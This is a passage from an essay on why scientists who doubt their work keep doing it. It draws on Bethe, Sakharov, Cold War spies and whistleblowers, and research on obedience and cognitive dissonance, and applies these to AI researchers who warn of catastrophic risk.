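Bethe's case is unusually well documented because he explained himself at almost every stage. In October 1949 Teller asked him to return to Los Alamos full-time. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hans Bethe's Interview (1982)*, he recalls deciding against it around the time he visited Oppenheimer in Princeton, though he could not tell what Oppenheimer thought. When the advisory committee asked him later that month whether the bomb was feasible, he added, unprompted, that the country should not build it. In February 1950 he told the director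 of Los Alamos that developing it was morally wrong and bad for national security. He said he might reconsider if war broke out.

In his April article, *1950: The Hydrogen Bomb*, Bethe (1950) argued that America's quarrel with the Soviet Union was mainly about means. In his view, Americans objected to labour camps, spying on friends and the suppression of free speech more than to the promise of a decent living for everyone, so they would invalidate their own cause if they fought with "mass slaughter". He thought the only valid reason to build the bomb was to deter the Soviets from using theirs, and he wanted the United States to promise never to use it first.

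The Korean War began in June 1950, and Bethe started work as a consultant that summer. He told a security hearing in 1954 that he had mainly hoped to prove a hydrogen bomb impossible (*Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). Such a proof would have protected both the United States and the Soviet Union, since neither could have built one. Galison and Bernstein give more weight to the war. The two explanations are compatible, and Bethe had said in February that war might change his mind.

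For several months his hope looked reasonable. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam calculated that Teller's design would need an extraordinary amount of tritium, a form of hydrogen that was very expensive to make. He and Fermi then found that the main fuel would probably stop burning. But these results ruled out only that design, and in early 1951 Ulam and Teller thought of another, which used radiation from an atomic bomb to compress the fuel. Oppenheimer later called it "technically sweet". Scientists who join a weapons project to prove that it can't succeed can rule out only the designs people have thought of, and they may help to find a better one.

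That June, Bethe presented the new idea to the advisory committee because Teller thought Oppenheimer and Rabi would take it better from Bethe. He then led the theoretical work on it. If he had joined only to prove the bomb impossible, he would have left at this point. He stayed because he thought the Soviets would make the same discovery, and he wanted America to have the weapon first.

Robert Wilson's group at Los Alamos had also found a new reason to continue when the old one lapsed, but Bethe had said before he joined that he might work on the bomb if the Soviets seemed likely to get it. Saying in advance what would change your mind, as Carlsmith did, doesn't always lead to leaving, since Bethe used his conditions to decide when to join.

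He later gave two further reasons, that someone else would have done the work and that at Los Alamos he "might still be a force for disarmament" (quoted in Garwin and von Hippel, 2005, *In Memoriam*). His hope partly came true. As an adviser to President Eisenhower, he proposed an official study of whether the United States could verify a ban on nuclear tests, chaired the panel that did it, and took part in the first expert talks with the Soviets in 1958. Those talks led to the 1963 treaty, which banned all but underground tests. But he was already one of the most respected physicists in the country, so he might have had the same influence without helping to build the hydrogen bomb.

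Bethe never came to like his work on the hydrogen bomb. In *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb*, a history he wrote in 1954, Bethe (1982) called the weapon "a calamity" but defended his part in it: "once one is engaged in a race, one clearly must endeavor to win it." He added that one can also try to prevent the race. He said his decisions had seemed logical, but that he sometimes wished he were "more consistent an idealist".

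Opponents of the hydrogen bomb who stayed on as advisers could also lose the government's trust. William Borden, an aide to McMahon, wrote in 1950 that opponents at the Atomic Energy Commission were "sincerely and loyally attempting to execute the decision", but he doubted that people with such strong feelings could do their best work. Others accused Oppenheimer of delaying the work. In 1954 the commission withdrew his security clearance, partly because he had opposed the bomb.

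### Sakharov and the balance of power

Sakharov worked on the Soviet hydrogen bomb from 1948 and spent 18 years at the Installation, a secret town east of Moscow. He wrote in his memoirs that he had thought the weapon essential to a balance with the United States, which would make war less likely. Bethe made the same argument on the American side. In his 1950 article, Bethe had warned that Truman's announcement may well have caused the Soviets to decide to build the bomb too. Scientists in each country could therefore cite the other's work as their reason to continue.

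Sakharov's first serious objections were to testing. Hydrogen bombs produce carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon. In 1950 Bethe used a half-life of 5,800 years for it and reasoned that such slow decay makes the radiation weak and unlikely to be dangerous. As with Glover's bandits, the damage to any one person was too small to notice, but in 1958 Sakharov added up the effects on everyone alive over thousands of years. He calculated that if no dose is too small to do harm, each megaton exploded would eventually kill thousands of people.

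Sakharov protested from inside the programme for years. In July 1961 he passed Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, a note arguing against new tests, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the other guests at dinner for meddling in politics. Sakharov went back to work and helped to design the largest bomb ever tested, which the Soviet Union exploded that October. The following year he tried to stop a test that he thought merely duplicated another, and wept at his desk when he failed.

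According to Time's *Sakharov*, an extract from Andrei Sakharov's memoirs, the minister in charge of the weapons programme called him a good scientist but "muddleheaded" as a politician. Officials demoted him and cut his pay by nearly half. In early 1968 he began an essay at the Installation, writing from seven to midnight. In it he warned of nuclear extinction and other dangers, and argued that the two sides needed to cooperate and allow free thought. His wife was ambivalent because she knew what publication might do to them and their three children, but she left the decision to him.

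Sakharov's essay appeared abroad in July 1968, and the Soviet authorities removed him from secret work. According to the biographical site sakharov.space, publishers outside the Soviet Union printed 18 million copies within two years. Sakharov (1981) acknowledged that even sympathetic critics had called his ideas naive, but he thought those ideas had anticipated important changes in world politics.

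Sakharov protested against nuclear testing while he was still working on weapons, and he stayed in that work until the government removed him. He said he felt compelled to speak partly because he had helped to develop the bomb and knew what a thermonuclear war would do. His protests count against the view of the biochemist Max Perutz, who saw little connection between the inventor and the dissident. In *Patriotic Work*, Perutz describes "two very different Sakharovs who hardly seem to have communicated with each other", the first of them blindly absorbed in his physics.

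AIP's *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* describes him as facing an old dilemma: "If not me, then who?" Weapons scientists often answer that someone else would build the bomb, so they may as well do it. Sakharov was much harder to replace as a critic, because few Soviet citizens matched his knowledge of the weapons or his reputation. He could therefore believe the bomb would have been built without him and still think he had to speak. He never repudiated his weapons work and continued to regard it as necessary.

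### Fuchs and Hall: disclosure in secret

Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall also helped the Soviet Union match the United States, but from inside Los Alamos. Neither knew the other was a spy. Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis, began passing secrets in 1941. By his own account, he had complete confidence in Soviet policy at the time and believed that the Western allies were deliberately letting Germany and Russia destroy each other. He had begun to doubt Soviet policy by the time he confessed in January 1950. He spent nine years in prison and then moved to East Germany.

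Fuchs said in his confession that he had divided his mind into compartments, one for friendship and one for deceit, and called this "controlled schizophrenia". His colleagues saw only a good physicist, and Bethe, who had supervised him at Los Alamos, still described him in 1954 as very hardworking. People who worked beside Fuchs every day could not tell where his loyalty lay, so outsiders are unlikely to learn much about a scientist's beliefs from his turning up for work.

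Hall's motive was closer to fear of the weapon itself. He arrived at Los Alamos aged 18 and approached Soviet contacts in New York in October 1944, just as he turned 19. The secrets he gave them included the principle of the plutonium bomb. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him, because the best evidence came from decoded Soviet messages that the government wanted to keep secret. In a statement published in Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel's *Bombshell* (1997), Hall said he had thought that "an American monopoly was dangerous and should be prevented". He admitted he had been immature and had misjudged the Soviet state, but still thought his younger self had been essentially right.

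Fuchs and Hall acted from conviction and at great personal risk. Fuchs's disclosures were crimes, and many Americans regarded him and, later, Hall as traitors. Legal questions aside, they differed from whistleblowers because they gave the Soviet government the means to copy a dangerous practice instead of telling someone who might stop it. Because they acted in secret, nobody could challenge their judgement about what Stalin would do with the information. Bohr had shared their worry about a nuclear monopoly, but he took it to the leaders who could change the policy.

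Fuchs's disclosures probably sped up the race. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the first Soviet bomb as essentially a copy of the Nagasaki bomb, based on plans Fuchs supplied. Bethe thought the information saved the Soviets a lot of wasted effort, but that they could not have used it without their own capable scientists and a great industrial programme. He doubted that Spain, for example, could have built a bomb with the same secrets.

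Fuchs also affected work on the hydrogen bomb. He had attended a secret conference on it in 1946, and American officials feared that he had given away something vital. Oppenheimer told them that the Soviets would be "marvelous indeed" if they could make any progress with what Fuchs knew. But Galison and Bernstein found that the fear helped push Truman into a secret order on 10 March 1950 to prepare for production before anyone knew whether the weapon would work. A disclosure can therefore increase a danger even when the information is nearly useless, because the country it came from has to guess what its enemy has learned.

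Hall's defenders can reply that an American monopoly on atomic bombs might have been worse. In November 1950, when Chinese troops were routing the American-led army in Korea, Truman implied in public that he might use atomic bombs there. Soviet bombs may have helped to restrain him. His European allies' alarm may have restrained him too, so nobody can say how much credit the spies deserve. Hall could not have known in 1944 which danger would be greater, and he could not take the secrets back once he had given them away.

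### Disclosure after years of service

Daniel Ellsberg worked on or near war plans for about a decade before he disclosed secrets to the American public. In 1959 he joined the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) he recalls that he declined to join its pension scheme because he did not expect to live long enough to collect. He took the job because he thought a Soviet surprise attack was likely and that better American plans would help to deter it.

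In 1961 Ellsberg drafted a question for the White House to put to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, asking how many people would die in the Soviet Union and China if the United States carried out its plans for general war. They answered that 275 million would die immediately and a total of 325 million within six months. With deaths in other countries, the total came to about 600 million. Ellsberg was horrified but carried on. He had been writing new guidance that would let a president spare cities and hold some weapons back, and he hoped it would make the plans less murderous.

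By 1969 Ellsberg had also worked on the Vietnam War and turned against it. That autumn he began copying a secret history of the war, later known as the Pentagon Papers, and a large collection of documents about nuclear planning. He decided to release the Vietnam papers first because people were dying in the war every day. The New York Times began publishing them in June 1971. His brother hid the nuclear documents in a compost heap and then at a rubbish dump, where a tropical storm buried them beyond recovery. Ellsberg told much of that story in 2017, from memory and declassified papers.

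Ellsberg thought nuclear war was a greater danger than Vietnam, but he dealt first with the war already in progress. That choice is hard to fault, since a nuclear war might never happen, yet his warning about nuclear war reached the public decades late. He also came to regret waiting so long over Vietnam. Up to 1969 his career had looked like that of a loyal planner, and he later wished he had released documents in 1964 or 1965, before the war escalated. He urged other officials not to wait until the bombs were falling.

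Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek took even longer to speak about the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 convention banning these weapons, but secretly expanded its work on them through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. Pasechnik directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. He had accepted generous funding to build up his own laboratory, and later said that the military purpose of the work had come to trouble him. In October 1989, on a business trip to Paris, he defected to Britain. He told his debriefers that the programme was far larger than Western intelligence had thought and that it included plague bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

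Alibek, a Kazakh military doctor, joined Biopreparat in 1975 and rose to become its deputy head. In *Biohazard* (1999), he writes that a KGB officer told him at the outset that a treaty banned the work, but that the Americans had signed it too and were certainly cheating. Alibek believed this and developed a more powerful form of anthrax. In December 1991 he joined a Soviet delegation that inspected American sites and found no weapons programme, since the United States had abandoned its own in 1969. He resigned within weeks and emigrated to America the following autumn.

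If Alibek's account is right, he sincerely believed his reason for staying, but it was false throughout his career and secrecy kept him from checking it. His resignation so soon after the inspections suggests that the reason had mattered to him, but the Soviet Union also collapsed that December, which ended much of his career. His account is partly a defence of himself, and other scientists have doubted some of his later claims about engineered viruses.

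Alibek's story also shows why the claim that "the enemy is doing it" deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets from people who need it to justify their work. Bethe's version was correct, unlike Alibek's, because the Soviets were working on a hydrogen bomb. But neither man could inspect the other side's laboratories when he decided to join.

### Gusterson at Livermore

Garwin and Gottfried, who both knew Bethe well, say the hydrogen bomb would always torment him. Historians write about people like Bethe because they were eminent and left a record of their doubts, so his case and Sakharov's do not show that weapons scientists in general live with a permanent moral struggle. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied more ordinary staff at the Livermore laboratory in California, which the government set up in 1952 as a second centre for nuclear weapons design.

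Gusterson had campaigned against nuclear weapons and wanted to understand how anyone could build them. He lived in Livermore from 1987 to 1989 and made shorter visits later. The laboratory would not let him into its classified areas, so he rented rooms in houses where employees lived, went to their churches and social clubs, and interviewed them at length. He also studied the activists who protested at the gates. He published the results in *Nuclear Rites* (1996).

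He found that the staff included liberals as well as conservatives, and that some had opposed the Vietnam War. Many went to church. They had often come for the interesting physics, the equipment and the freedom from university politics. He did not find them tormented about their work. Most had thought about whether it was right and had concluded that it was, because nuclear weapons existed to deter war. Some told him they would have found it harder to work on conventional weapons, because armies actually use those to kill people.

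Training made designers more confident in this conclusion. A new designer spent years learning from senior colleagues, running computer calculations and preparing for a nuclear test under the Nevada desert. Gusterson compared the tests to initiation rituals. When a device exploded as its designers had predicted, they felt they could control nuclear weapons, which made it easier to trust deterrence. Colleagues treated ethics as a private matter for each person to settle, so they seldom discussed it together.

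Gusterson thought it a mistake to assume that calm people must be hiding distress. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton had offered an explanation based on buried guilt, in which a person forms a second self to do the troubling work. But if anguish and calm both count as proof of guilt, nothing the staff could say would count against the theory. Gusterson also found that the activists had learned their fear from films, talks and one another, much as the scientists had learned their confidence.

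His evidence has limits. The people most troubled by nuclear weapons had probably never applied to Livermore, and others may have left before he arrived. Employees may also have been reluctant to admit doubts to a visitor who had campaigned against their work. These gaps suggest that recruitment and resignation had already removed some of the people who would have been tormented by the work, but they don't support the assumption that those who remained were secretly in torment.

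Livermore is therefore a poor place to measure what share of sincerely worried people stay. Its staff knew that nuclear weapons could destroy civilisation, but most believed that their own work made this less likely, so they had no conflict to resolve by leaving. Researchers who asked them only whether the weapons were dangerous would have counted them as worried insiders. The timing of the survey would matter too, because someone who arrived with doubts might have lost them by his first successful test.

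The end of the Cold War removed the enemy that Livermore's staff had spent their careers deterring. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, and the laboratories had to keep the existing ones reliable without tests. In 1995 Bethe, aged 88, used the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima to ask scientists in every country to stop developing and making nuclear weapons. He no longer argued that somebody else would do the work. He said individual scientists could still influence disarmament "by withholding their skills".

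## The psychology of carrying on while in doubt

People who say they would resign from a job that might kill everyone are predicting their own behaviour, and such predictions can be badly wrong. *To defy or not to defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012) compared what students in Amsterdam thought they would do about an unethical request with what other students did when they received it.

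A stern, formally dressed researcher met 149 students one at a time and asked each to name a few fellow students. He then described an experiment in Rome in which six people had spent time unable to see or hear anything. All six had panicked and some had hallucinated. Two had asked to stop, but the researchers had carried on to avoid spoiling their data. He wanted to repeat the experiment on students, whose brains might be more sensitive. He needed an enthusiastic message to persuade the students who had been named to take part. The message had to include two words from a short list, such as "exciting" and "superb", and could not mention the harmful effects.

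The researcher left each student alone for three minutes to think, and then for seven more in a room with a computer, a mailbox and some forms. Anyone who thought the isolation experiment unethical could use a form to report it anonymously to a university committee. The experiment was fictitious, but the students did not know that. The psychologists also described the situation to 138 other students at the same university and asked what they and the average student would do.

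| Response | What students did | What others predicted for themselves | What others predicted for the average student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed | 76.5% | 3.6% | 18.8% |
| Refused | 14.1% | 31.9% | 43.9% |
| Reported the experiment | 9.4% | 64.5% | 37.3% |

These figures understate how many students complied, because nine of the 14 who reported the experiment had also written the message. In total, 123 of the 149 students (83%) did what the researcher asked. The nine who did both resemble insiders who object to their organisation's work but keep doing it.

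If the two groups of students were alike, at least 73% of them would have predicted that they would defy the researcher and then obeyed him. A critic who says "if I believed that, I would quit" is making the same kind of prediction. The experiment is less informative about whether people act against their beliefs, because the psychologists did not establish beforehand who thought the request was wrong. Some of the obedient students may have seen little harm in it. Others gave explanations such as "It was expected of me, that's why I continued".

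### How far a student experiment carries over

The students had known the researcher for a few minutes and could refuse without penalty. An insider has years to think and colleagues to consult, which should make it easier to act on a doubt, but she also has a career and friends to lose. The usual definition of whistleblowing, which *Whistleblowing Paradigms* (Fischer and Gollwitzer, 2023) cites, covers only members of an organisation, and a student who visits a laboratory for 40 minutes is hardly a member.

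The share who obey also depends heavily on the situation. In an earlier experiment, *Defying unjust authority* (2010), Bocchiaro and Zimbardo told participants to make increasingly hostile comments to another person whenever he failed a task. Only 30% obeyed to the end. We therefore can't take 77%, or any other laboratory figure, as the share of worried insiders who stay.

Personality did not predict who would defy the researcher in Amsterdam. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of six broad traits, including honesty, or in how much they usually cared about other people's gains. But with only 14 whistleblowers, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Dungan, Young and Waytz surveyed 150 people from many professions and found that concern for others and loyalty were linked to whistleblowing, according to Chicago Booth Review, so character may affect who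 speaks up at work. The respondents had expected organisational factors to matter much more than they did.

### Obedience, or belief in a cause

The Amsterdam experiment took its basic design from Stanley Milgram, who began his studies of obedience at Yale in 1961. Milgram told volunteers that they were helping with research on learning. Whenever a man in another room gave a wrong answer, they were told to give him a stronger electric shock, up to 450 volts. The shocks were fake and the man was an accomplice. In the first published study, 26 of 40 volunteers (65%) continued to 450 volts, though many protested or trembled. Milgram thought those who obeyed had entered an "agentic state", in which people see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and stop feeling responsible.

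In one variation of Milgram's obedience experiment, two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to continue, and only four of the 40 participants then went on to 450 volts. Wilson's group at Los Alamos had no such example to follow, because Rotblat had been ordered not to discuss his reasons for leaving.

The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher offer a rival explanation, which they call engaged followership. They argue that Milgram's volunteers carried on because they identified with the scientific project and thought it worthwhile. *Dynamics of disobedience* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2017) recalls that Milgram encouraged this by giving each volunteer a socially useful purpose for the research. The experimenter also had a set of prompts for people who hesitated, the last of which told them they had no other choice. When Jerry Burger repeated part of the study in the 2000s,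 everyone who heard that prompt refused to go on, although it was the plainest order and should have worked best on people who were simply obeying orders.

Some of Milgram's volunteers also doubted that the shocks were real. Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) later analyzed his records and found that those who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop. The 65% figure therefore probably exaggerates how many people would knowingly go that far.

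Engaged followership fits AI researchers better than blind obedience does, since they can find other jobs and some criticise their employers in public. It also fits Wilson's description of his "patriotic fever". Someone who identifies with a project can sincerely warn that it is dangerous and still want it to succeed, so she may feel little conflict about staying.

### Changing beliefs to fit the work

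Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of having thoughts that conflict, such as "this work could kill people" and "I do this work". Leon Festinger, who proposed the theory in 1957, argued that people try to reduce this discomfort, often by changing their opinion to match what they have done.

The classic test is Festinger and Carlsmith's *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959). Male students at Stanford spent half an hour loading spools onto a tray and another half hour turning pegs. The experimenter then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks had been fun. Afterwards an interviewer asked how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. The average rating was −0.45 among students who had not lied, −0.05 among those who had lied for $20, and +1.35 among those who had lied for $1. Students paid $20 had an excuse for lying and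 could go on thinking that the tasks were dull, while those paid $1 had less of an excuse and seem to have decided that they had enjoyed them.

Festinger and Carlsmith thought that the amount of dissonance depends on a ratio:

D / (D + C)

D stands for all the thoughts that clash with what the person did, and C for all the thoughts that support it. An insider can lower the ratio D/(D + C) by becoming less afraid, which reduces D, or by finding more reasons to stay, which increases C. In a made-up example, D is 6 and C is 2, so the ratio is 0.75. If the insider finds more reasons to stay and C rises to 12, the ratio falls to 0.33, although she is just as frightened as before. That could describe people who publish a high estimate of the risk alongside several reasons for working on AI.

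In cognitive dissonance theory, pay helps justify doing work that conflicts with one's beliefs. A researcher on a very high salary can justify her work by the money, as the students paid $20 to lie could justify lying. She should therefore have less need to talk herself out of her fears than a government scientist on a modest salary. People who accuse AI researchers of self-deception tend to miss this implication.

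#### The replication of 2024

The 1959 experiment had only 20 students in each group. Festinger and Carlsmith also discarded the results of 11 others, six of whom had refused the money, told the truth or tried to put matters right afterwards. Leaving out people who resist can create an effect where there is none, because they are probably the least likely to change their minds.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested a later version of the experiment that varies freedom of choice instead of money. They recruited 4,898 people at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Some wrote arguments for an unpopular policy at their own university, usually higher tuition fees. The experimenters reminded half of these writers that they were free to refuse and told the rest to write. A third group wrote about other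 policies.

In the replication, feeling free to refuse made no detectable difference to how much people changed their opinions. The usual version of the theory predicts that people who feel free to refuse will change their opinions more, because they can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote. The two groups' opinions ended up 0.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary), in the opposite direction from the prediction. The 1983 experiment on which the replication was based had reported a gap of 2.4, with ten people in each group. Writing the arguments did have a small effect of 0.26 standard deviations, whether or not people felt free to refuse.

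This small effect could come from dissonance, or people may have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments. Those who wrote for the unpopular policy did feel more conflicted. But among the writers who were free to refuse, those who felt most conflicted liked the policy least afterwards, which does not fit well with the idea that people change their opinions to relieve discomfort.

Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *When Replication Fails* that the replication does not refute the whole theory. Critics had objected that even the students who received a plain instruction felt fairly free, so both groups may have experienced dissonance. Sleegers and colleagues reply that some earlier experiments reported success even though their participants had felt freer still. They also warn that the theory allows so many ways to reduce dissonance that almost any result can be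 made to fit it. Evidence from outside the laboratory has not supported the theory. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a later preprint, cites studies in which being forced into military service did not lead people to justify it, and painful initiations did not make fraternity members more loyal.

The evidence suggests that a researcher who has to argue for her company's policies may come to like them slightly more. It gives much less support to the popular idea that people who stay in a troubling job come to believe nothing is wrong with it.

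#### Investing more after bad news

Escalation of commitment, which may have affected Wilson's group, means putting more into a failing course of action because one feels responsible for it. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to act as managers dividing research money between two parts of a company. Some chose which part to fund, while others took over after someone else had chosen. They then learned whether the investment had gone well or badly and divided more money. Students whose own choice had gone badly put about 65% of the new money into the same part, more than any other group did.

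Attempts to replicate Staw's escalation of commitment effect have produced inconsistent results. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no sign of it among 365 participants, who instead put more money into the more promising projects. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a catalogue entry on replications of Staw's study, lists a second replication with mixed results. A third, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), partly supported Staw's findings.

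People may also persist for their reputations. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) found that others trust decision makers who stick to a course of action. A manager might therefore continue with a doubtful project to look reliable, even if he doesn't need to justify his choice to himself.

Staw's effect, where it occurs, should apply most to founders and executives. They chose to build a frontier AI company, so the break-ins of summer 2026 reflected on their own decision. A researcher who has been there six months has much less to defend.

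### Sharing out responsibility

In 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané asked students to discuss college life over an intercom, each in a separate room. Each student then heard what sounded like another participant having a seizure but was a recording. Among students who thought nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The share fell to 62% when they thought one other person was listening and to 31% when they thought four were. Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each person feels less obliged to act when others could.

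However, the victim was not necessarily worse off in a larger group. If five listeners each have a 31% chance of helping and decide independently, the chance that at least one helps is 84%, almost the same as with a single listener. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) found a similar rate in security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, where at least one bystander stepped in about nine times out of ten.

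Diffusion of responsibility, in which each person expects someone else to prevent a harm, is more damaging when many people have to act together. One helper is enough for a person having a seizure, but one resignation rarely stops a large research programme. If each of 2,000 researchers is unlikely to object, a few will probably object and the work will go on. The replaceability argument is different because an insider who thinks she is replaceable expects someone else to cause the harm if she leaves.

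The psychologist Albert Bandura listed diffusion of responsibility as one of eight ways people stop applying their own moral standards, a process he called moral disengagement. All of them except blaming the victims have recognisable examples in weapons or AI work.

| Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|
| Giving harmful work a worthy purpose | Alibek developed anthrax to defend his country against an American programme that no longer existed |
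| Using mild language | Los Alamos scientists called the bomb the "gadget" |
| Comparing the work with something worse | Some Livermore staff told Gusterson that conventional weapons would trouble them more |
| Leaving responsibility to those in authority | By Rotblat's account, most of his colleagues let others decide what to do with the bomb |
| Sharing responsibility with a group | A researcher regards herself as one of hundreds of people training a model |
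| Ignoring or playing down the consequences | Wilson did not really understand what he was making until he saw the test |
| Seeing the victims as less than human | An AI worker described people to Jasmine Sun as "the monkeys" |

Some evidence suggests that people who do harmful work think in these ways. Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo (2005) compared prison staff who carried out executions with guards who took no part. The executioners were more inclined to justify the death penalty, disclaim personal responsibility and dehumanise the condemned. But the study can't show whether the work led to these attitudes, because guards who already approved of executions may have been more willing to carry them out.

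Bandura's list describes what people think but doesn't establish whether they are mistaken. Both Alibek's false justification and Bethe's correct one would belong in the first row. "Gadget" was partly a code word to protect a secret. An insider who says another company would be more reckless is comparing her work with something worse, but she may be right.

### Lifton's second self

In *The Nazi Doctors* (1986), Robert Jay Lifton argued that physicians at Auschwitz had one self that took part in killing and another that still thought of itself as a humane doctor and a good father. He called this doubling. He had first described psychic numbing, a loss of the capacity to feel in the face of mass death, among survivors of Hiroshima. In *The Genocidal Mentality* (1990), Lifton and the sociologist Eric Markusen extended both ideas to people who designed nuclear weapons and planned their use.

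Doubling and psychic numbing are Lifton's interpretations of long interviews. For the book on Auschwitz, he interviewed 29 men who had been prominent in Nazi medicine, along with other Nazi professionals and 80 former prisoners who had worked in the medical blocks. The former Nazis were recalling events from more than 30 years earlier and had strong reasons to present themselves as decent. No test distinguishes a second self from ordinary self-deception or from behaving differently at work and at home.

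Applying these ideas to weapons laboratories requires a further assumption, because the survivors had seen mass death and most weapons designers had not. Fuchs described a "controlled schizophrenia" that sounds like doubling, but he used it to deceive his colleagues, not to bear the thought of the bomb. Gusterson's findings at Livermore also count against the theory.

Psychologists have measured a narrower form of numbing, in which people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake. In a 1997 study, David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked students about aid that would save 4,500 people in a refugee camp. The students valued the aid less when the camp held 250,000 people than when it held 11,000. People can respond weakly to a very large number, such as the population of the world, without having a second self.

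### Accepting an argument without feeling it

Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that many AI leaders accept the case for danger in the abstract but don't fully believe it. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they distinguish what people say in public, what they tell themselves and what they expect to happen. Before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world but that "in the meantime, there will be great companies". Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that someone who was picturing the deaths of his friends and their children would talk like that. They say the remark has what the economist Bryan Caplan calls a "missing mood", because it expresses no grief, horror or urge to prevent the outcome.

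They guess that some executives had heard the arguments and feared looking foolish if they dismissed them. Taking the danger seriously made the executives sound visionary to some people, and joking about it made them seem unworried. This was easier in 2015, before ChatGPT, when the end of the world was an exciting story remote from their own experience.

The philosopher Tamar Gendler (2008) described a similar gap between belief and feeling. A visitor on a glass walkway above a canyon may be certain that it is safe but tremble anyway. Gendler called this automatic response an "alief", as distinct from a belief. A half-convinced AI executive would be the reverse case, like someone who judges the walkway unsafe but walks across it calmly. It is hard to say whether such a person believes in the danger, because belief normally shows in what people say, feel and do, and here what the person says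 conflicts with what they feel and do.

#### Getting used to high risks

People may also stop reacting to a risk because they hear about it so often. Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI researchers standing around the water cooler trading their figures for "p(doom)", the chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as human extinction. In one interview, Dario Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at between 10% and 25%, and pointed out that this left a 75% to 90% chance of everything going fine. His figures are at least 10,000 times higher than the chance of serious structural failure that engineers generally accept for a bridge over 50 years, which is below 1 in 100,000, and the accident would be far worse.

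The comparison is unfair in one respect, because engineers calculate their risks from long experience and AI researchers mostly guess. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a guess can be too low as well as too high, and that being unable to calculate the risk of such a project is itself alarming.

Their supplement also gives an example from medicine. By the 1950s, anaesthesia killed between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000, and the rate stayed there for more than two decades. Anaesthetists never denied that patients were dying, but the risk compared well with others in medicine, so they seem to have treated each death as an unpreventable tragedy. In the 1980s they adopted simple standards for monitoring patients, and the death rate eventually fell to about a hundredth of what it had been. People can evidently know about a risk, care about it and still get used to it, so someone who talks casually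 about p(doom) may still believe the number.

#### Is calm a sign of disbelief?

An American man in his mid-fifties has roughly a 10% chance of dying within ten years. He may know this and still go to work, make jokes and plan his holidays. Soldiers and deep-sea fishermen also stay calm in jobs that could kill them. Hubinger puts the chance of everyone dying over the same period only somewhat higher, so we shouldn't expect Hubinger to look terrified every day. These examples explain how someone can live calmly with a mortal risk, but they don't justify helping to create one. The man in his fifties is not causing his own ageing, and a fisherman risks few lives besides his own and his crew's.

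Some people in the field do express fear. Clune says he has lost sleep over the danger. If Coxon is right that executives are more frightened in private than in public, outsiders see less fear than the executives feel. A leader who was visibly distraught in every interview would probably not persuade many people, and his staff would still need him to make decisions.

The claim that someone only half believes a warning is also hard to refute. If she stays in the field and is calm, a critic can say that she doesn't feel the danger, and if she is distressed, that she doesn't feel it enough. Only leaving would count as full belief, but this assumes what the critic is trying to prove, that people who stay don't fully believe the warning.

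A better test would look at decisions that don't affect her career or reputation. Ellsberg passes it, since he feared nuclear war enough to turn down RAND's pension scheme. But this test works only for people who think disaster is likely. Someone who puts the risk at 10% still has a 90% chance of needing a pension and would be wise to save for one. Geoffrey Irving, who puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, would have more reason to change his plans, depending on when he expects it to happen.

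Half-held belief may still be common, and if it is, the argument from staying is partly right. Some insiders would be saying what they really think but lack the conviction to act on it. Their warnings would still deserve some weight, because a person can assess an argument correctly without being moved by it. Yudkowsky and Soares hedge their account with phrases such as "or so we guess". They add that this explanation may not even be needed, since people have often done profitable and admired work whose harms lay far in the future.

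### What a psychological explanation leaves open

All these mechanisms could affect someone who is right to stay. A safety researcher whose work reduces the risk may identify with her company, share responsibility with her colleagues and grow used to frightening numbers. Psychology can explain departures too. A person might resign because his friends outside the company disapprove of it, or because he would enjoy being known for his courage, and the danger he described could still be real.

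Evidence of bias is a reason to trust an insider's judgement less, but it doesn't show that the opposite judgement is correct. Whether she should keep working there still depends on what her work does and what would happen if she left.

Feynman may have been right to condemn himself for not reconsidering his work when Germany surrendered. But whether the work should have continued that summer depended on the war with Japan and on how the bomb would affect the peace afterwards. A physicist who had thought hard about both might also have stayed.

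## What organisations do with internal dissent

James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, as the United States moved from a limited commitment in Vietnam to a full-scale war. He and some of his superiors came to doubt the policy. *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968) describes how the government listened to the doubters but continued the policy.

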